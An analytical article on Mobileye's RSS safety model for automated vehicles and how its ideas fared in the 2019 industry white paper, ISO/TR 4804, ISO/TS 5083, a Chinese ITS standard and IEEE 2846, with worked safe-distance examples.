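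The choice of parameters is the most serious difficulty, because the proof depends on it. *VLM-CASE* (2026) concludes that no single set suits all conditions. It cites a 2019 argument by Koopman and colleagues that braking and road grip vary so much that fixed values will be either unsafe or too cautious. Weast illustrated the problem with a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3, which can brake at 12.57 m/s², and a 1996 Honda Civic, which can brake at 8.19 m/s². In the worked example, the safe distance would be about 66 m behind the Porsche and 57 m behind the Civic. On a wet road, where the rear car might brake at only 3 m/s², the original 56.5 m would become almost 77 m.

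Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set reasonable values, which could differ between robots and people and between dry roads, wet roads, ice and snow. Weast said that the values are "not static, but dynamic based on the situation", and left open what the value of B should be. This answers the criticism that RSS is rigid, but somebody still has to choose the numbers, and the car has to determine which ones apply.

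One option is to learn them from traffic. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how other vehicles will move, estimates acceleration and braking limits from the vehicles' past movements, partly to avoid excessive caution. That makes sense for prediction, but basing the safety proof on it would be risky. Most drivers rarely brake as hard as they can, so their usual behaviour is little guide to what they will do in an emergency.

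*ScenePilot* (2026) calls RSS's safe distances intentionally conservative, which it considers desirable in a car on the road but a hindrance when searching for critical test scenarios. The 56.5 m in the example is a gap of 2.8 seconds, and on a busy road other drivers would keep moving into it. Mobileye anticipated this problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made usefulness one of their three design goals, along with agreement with human judgement and ease of verification, and they expected robots to react faster and brake harder than people. If the rear car can rely on braking at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance drops to about 26 m, or 1.3 seconds. The objection that RSS is too cautious is therefore weak for a car with good brakes on a dry road and much stronger in the rain.

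RSS can also assign responsibility awkwardly when a car departs from the proper response and somebody else benefits, according to *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025). For example, a driver might move too close to the car in front to give a lorry coming up fast from behind room to stop. RSS would count this as improper even if it prevented a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had considered requiring the front car to speed up in such cases but rejected the idea, because the car might then have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another. Under the existing rules, a car can work out its limits for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest. These rules exclude some good manoeuvres but never contradict each other, which seems a reasonable trade-off for a safety check.

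### Does the white paper build on RSS?

Intel's announcement said that the white paper "builds on" RSS, which is fair for drive planning but misleading for the paper as a whole. Removing RSS would have meant rewriting most of the drive-planning section, much of FS_4 and a few sentences on prediction and traffic rules. The twelve principles, the other twelve capabilities, the system of degraded driving modes and almost all of the testing chapter could have stayed the same. A carmaker could also follow the whole paper using a different formal model instead of RSS.

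Intel's narrower claim, that the white paper highlights RSS under drive planning, is much more accurate, although the term "RSS" never appears in the text. Omitting the name probably made it easier for partners with their own models, such as Aptiv, to sign. If anything, the single citation understates Mobileye's contribution to the drive planning pages, because the concepts and much of the vocabulary come from the 2017 paper.

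## From white paper to ISO documents

The white paper was not binding, so its lasting effect depended on whether a standards body took it up. The eleven companies called the July 2019 text a first version and intended the next to be a proposal for international standardization. In slides from December 2019, Wood and colleagues reported that they had applied on 4 September to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for a technical report. They had held the first workshop on the new text in November and expected ISO to publish it in 2020.

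ISO kept to that schedule. It published ISO/TR 4804 in December 2020, withdrew it at the end of April 2025 and replaced it with ISO/TS 5083. It began revising ISO/TS 5083 in December 2025.

A technical report (TR) can describe methods but contains no requirements. A technical specification (TS) can contain both requirements and recommendations, though it is not yet a full International Standard. Neither is law, so a carmaker has to follow one only if a regulator or a customer's contract requires it.

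### ISO/TR 4804: the white paper with a new cover

ISO sells the full texts but publishes the contents lists, forewords and many of the definitions for free. These show that ISO/TR 4804, *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (2020), is recognisably the white paper. It keeps the chapter title "Systematically developing dependability to support safety by design" and covers capabilities, elements, a generic architecture and testing in the same order. The first two appendices also keep their letters, A for the development examples and B for neural networks.

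The most visible change is the word "cybersecurity" in the title. A new annex sets out principles of safety and cybersecurity, and another lists proposed standards over about a dozen pages.

The overall goal also changed a little. The report includes "avoidance of unreasonable risk", which is how the car industry's existing standards define safety, alongside the positive risk balance. ISO describes a positive risk balance as one concept developers can consider when deciding how much risk is acceptable. Its note on the term also refers to the number of crashes, while the white paper's goal was less harm overall. A system with fewer but deadlier crashes would satisfy the note and could still fail the white paper's goal.

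### ISO/TS 5083: requirements at the front, the white paper at the back

The second ISO document, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), is much further from the white paper. According to its foreword, it has a fully revised scope and new objectives and requirements. The main text takes up 38 pages, and the annexes, all marked as informative, fill another 113.

Much of the white paper's method is now optional. The main text has 21 headings that begin with "Example solution", including those for the capabilities, the elements and a "quantitative risk balance". Five of them share a single page, so the details must be in the annexes. A developer has to define criteria for acceptable risk, but comparing the car with human drivers appears to be only one way to do this.

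| | White paper (2019) | ISO/TR 4804 (2020) | ISO/TS 5083 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Non-binding | Informative | Requirements, plus informative examples |
| Risk goal | Positive risk balance | Positive risk balance and no unreasonable risk | Developer sets criteria; risk balance is an example |
| Capabilities and elements | Core of the method | Core of the method | Examples |
| Minimal risk condition | Can include slow driving | Need not be a stop | Must be a stop |
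| Neural networks | Appendix B | Annex B | Annex B, widened to AI |
| Drive planning | Section of its own | In the title of a testing clause | In no clause title |

The definitions changed too. ISO/TR 4804 defined "capability", "element", "fail-degraded" and "positive risk balance", but the new list of definitions includes none of them.

The new definition of a minimal risk condition has the clearest technical effect. ISO now requires a "stable, stopped condition", so two of the Highway Pilot's three conditions, slow driving and a takeover by the driver, no longer qualify. A car can presumably still slow down when dirt covers a sensor, but its designers can't treat slow driving as the final state after a failure.

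ISO/TS 5083 also adds a requirement that developers build a safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe for a particular use in a particular environment). The white paper had left open how to combine test drives, simulation and other evidence, and a safety case at least gives developers a format for doing so. One of the ISO document's examples is validation by calculating collision rates, which sounds close to BMW's later method.

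Other additions include training for users, instructions for first responders and the organisation of a robotaxi service. A whole clause covers operation after launch, including software changes and the handling of crashes. The scope expressly includes trucks and buses, whereas the white paper dealt with passenger cars. The title no longer mentions cybersecurity, although the text still covers it.

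The document does not apply to systems that were in operation or under development before it was published, which limits its immediate effect. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 was already on the road by then, so it is exempt. Because development takes years, most automated vehicles that go on sale in the late 2020s could probably claim the same exemption.

On 1 December 2025, seven months after publishing the 2025 edition, ISO registered a project for the next one. The project is at stage 20.00, the start of drafting. ISO has again registered it as a technical specification, so a full International Standard is not the immediate aim. The 2025 edition remains in force.

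### Whether the RSS passages survived

Mobileye presented the ISO report as progress for RSS. Its post *Responsibility Sensitive Safety Gains Traction Worldwide* argued that ISO had adopted the white paper as a technical report, and that the white paper includes RSS in its drive-planning element. The post has no date, but in it Mobileye expected IEEE's standard on automated driving decisions "early next year", so the company probably wrote it in 2020, before ISO published its text. The post is therefore better evidence about the white paper than about the published ISO report.

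ISO/TR 4804 still covers drive planning. One clause covers the testing of "interpretation and prediction, drive planning and traffic rules", and a section of about twelve pages covers the elements. The RSS passages may well be there, given how much else the committee kept. The list of definitions omits "danger threshold" and "proper response", the two terms that most clearly came from Mobileye, but this is only weak evidence that the committee removed them, since a text can use a term without listing it.

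Wording from RSS is less likely to have survived in ISO/TS 5083. If any remains, it is most probably in the annex of design examples, where it would not be binding. Public sources do not settle the question for either document. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* lists relevant standards and describes a Chinese one as using RSS as its basis, but makes no such claim for "ISO 4804", which it lists under the white paper's title.

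The public record also doesn't show whether Intel or Mobileye employees worked on the ISO texts. ISO's forewords name committees, never companies, and its members are national standards bodies, so an Intel engineer would have joined through a country's delegation. Some participants publicise their role. HORIBA MIRA's *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed*, for instance, says that the British engineering company led the UK delegation. Neither Intel nor Mobileye seems to have made a similar statement. Intel was one of the companies behind the application, so it would be a little surprising if it had taken no part in the first report, but that is a guess.

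### The Chinese standard

Intel was also promoting RSS by a separate route, in which its role is well documented. In January 2019, six months before the white paper, Intel (2019) announced that China ITS had approved a proposal to base a safety standard for automated vehicles' decisions on RSS. Intel would chair the working group, whose members included Tsinghua University, Tongji University, the mapping company Autonavi and a highway research institute. The group was to define safety thresholds, dangerous situations and proper responses, and to develop ways to measure them in Chinese traffic.

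The group produced standard 0116-2019, on the safety assurance of automated vehicles' decisions. According to Mobileye, the standard uses RSS to define the minimum safe distance, a dangerous situation and the proper response. RSS is the foundation of the standard, a much larger role than it has in the white paper.

Its reach is harder to judge. Mobileye lists the full name of China ITS as the China ITS Industry Alliance. An industry alliance can recommend a standard to its members but cannot impose one on every carmaker in China. Intel called China ITS "the standards body for the world's largest passenger vehicle market", which makes it sound like a government agency.

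### How the IEEE project moved away from a single model

The American effort began with a similar aim. In December 2019, Intel said that IEEE 2846, a standard which Weast's working group was to write, would establish "a formal rules-based mathematical model" for automated vehicles' decisions, along with tests and tools for checking vehicles against it. Intel said the first version would appear within a year.

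IEEE (2020) reported that Weast's group had revised the project's formal authorization between March and June. The standard would now describe the minimum assumptions that any safety model should make about other road users. It would still include a conforming model, but only as an example. The group's other two officers came from Waymo and Uber. One task force surveyed existing models, including RSS, rulebooks and Nvidia's Safety Force Field.

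IEEE did not explain the change, but it may have reflected the group's membership. Aptiv and Nvidia were members with safety models of their own and had little to gain from making Mobileye's the standard, though they could agree with Mobileye that a safety model needs assumptions. The timing was awkward for Intel, which had recommended RSS to Congress only months earlier.

The work also took longer than Intel had predicted. According to IEEE (2022), the board approved the standard on 24 March 2022 and published it on 22 April.

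### What IEEE 2846 specifies

The standard lists common driving scenarios and, for each one, the properties of other road users that a developer must make assumptions about. IEEE (2022) explained the method in a January overview. The group described a scenario, identified the properties that govern each road user's movement, judged which ones mattered for safety, and then wrote the assumptions.

When the automated car follows another vehicle, the developer must assume a maximum for how hard that vehicle can brake, which is B in the RSS formula. When the car drives alongside a cyclist, the assumptions include the cyclist's maximum sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. Other scenarios cover oncoming traffic, junctions and people hidden behind a bus or a building.

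The assumptions have to cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", meaning technically possible and with "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The scenario lists use symbols for the limits, and the developer has to find the numbers. These can differ widely. A companion review of 30 technical documents gives an average walking speed of 1.5 m/s at one kind of crosswalk, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers in one source, and 12.4 m/s for a runner, which is about as fast as the best sprinters.

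Suppose a car is passing a parked bus at 30 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind the bus, 3 metres from the car's path. With a response time of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², the car needs about 8.5 metres to stop. A pedestrian moving at 1.5 m/s takes two seconds to reach the car's path. The car would travel almost 17 metres in that time, so it can either stop or get past first. A pedestrian moving at 4.6 m/s takes only 0.65 seconds, and if the car is between about 5.5 and 8.5 metres away when the pedestrian steps out, it can't stop in time or get past first. If a developer assumes the faster speed, the car has to slow down before it reaches the bus.

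RSS turns such assumptions into a safe distance and a required response. IEEE 2846 covers only the assumptions, so a company can use it with RSS, a rulebook or something else. In the earlier example of two cars at 72 km/h, the RSS distance was 56.5 metres with B = 8 m/s². German rules, which the IEEE overview cites, allow a system to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². With that value, the distance becomes 61.5 metres.

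Some of Mobileye's thinking is still visible in the purely informative part of IEEE 2846, which lists attributes shared by the safety models it reviewed. Two of these are that a model "defines a hazardous situation" and "defines proper responses", and "proper response" is the term RSS uses.

The ISO documents cover the design, testing and operation of the whole automated system, while IEEE 2846 concerns one input to its driving decisions. On the working group's home page, IEEE says the standard does not cover errors of perception or prediction, or guarantee the safety of the overall system. The two can be used together. The overview cites ISO/TR 4804 as an example of a reference architecture, and describes a design in which a monitor checks each planned path against the assumptions.

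The overview also included the bolder claim that "only IEEE 2846 provides a framework for acceptable risk". This is hard to defend because, according to the same slides, the standard's test methods set no pass or fail criteria. A list of assumptions without values also cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. ISO/TS 5083 now has a clause on that subject.

### IEEE 2846 and RSS in 2025 and 2026

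Weast stepped down as chair in 2022 when he moved to a new position at Intel, and IEEE (2022) named Francesca Favaro of Waymo as acting chair. The group then worked on two additions to the standard. IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, guides developers through applying the standard, including how to choose and validate values. An amendment, IEEE 2846a, adds scenarios and types of road user. IEEE (2024) had hoped to publish both by the end of 2024, but the amendment did not become available until May 2026.

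By then, neither Intel nor Mobileye was a voting member. IEEE (2026) listed eight: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. IEEE did not name the four other companies that took part without a vote, so Intel or Mobileye could be among them. The group's formal link to ISO is with the working group on test scenarios, which belongs to a different subcommittee from the one responsible for ISO/TS 5083.

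There is little sign that regulators have adopted IEEE 2846. When the standard was new, Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* reported that governments around the world were reviewing it. In 2026 IEEE mentioned only that agencies such as the US Department of Transportation occasionally attended meetings as observers.

Mobileye still uses the RSS name and listed it among its pioneering technologies in a December 2025 release. However, the company sought outside approval for its Level 4 system under European law. Mobileye (2026) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German certification body, had spent a year reviewing its safety management and had issued a formal recommendation in March 2026 under Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. The auditors examined the company's processes, policies and division of responsibilities. The announcement does not mention RSS, IEEE 2846 or either of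 the ISO documents.
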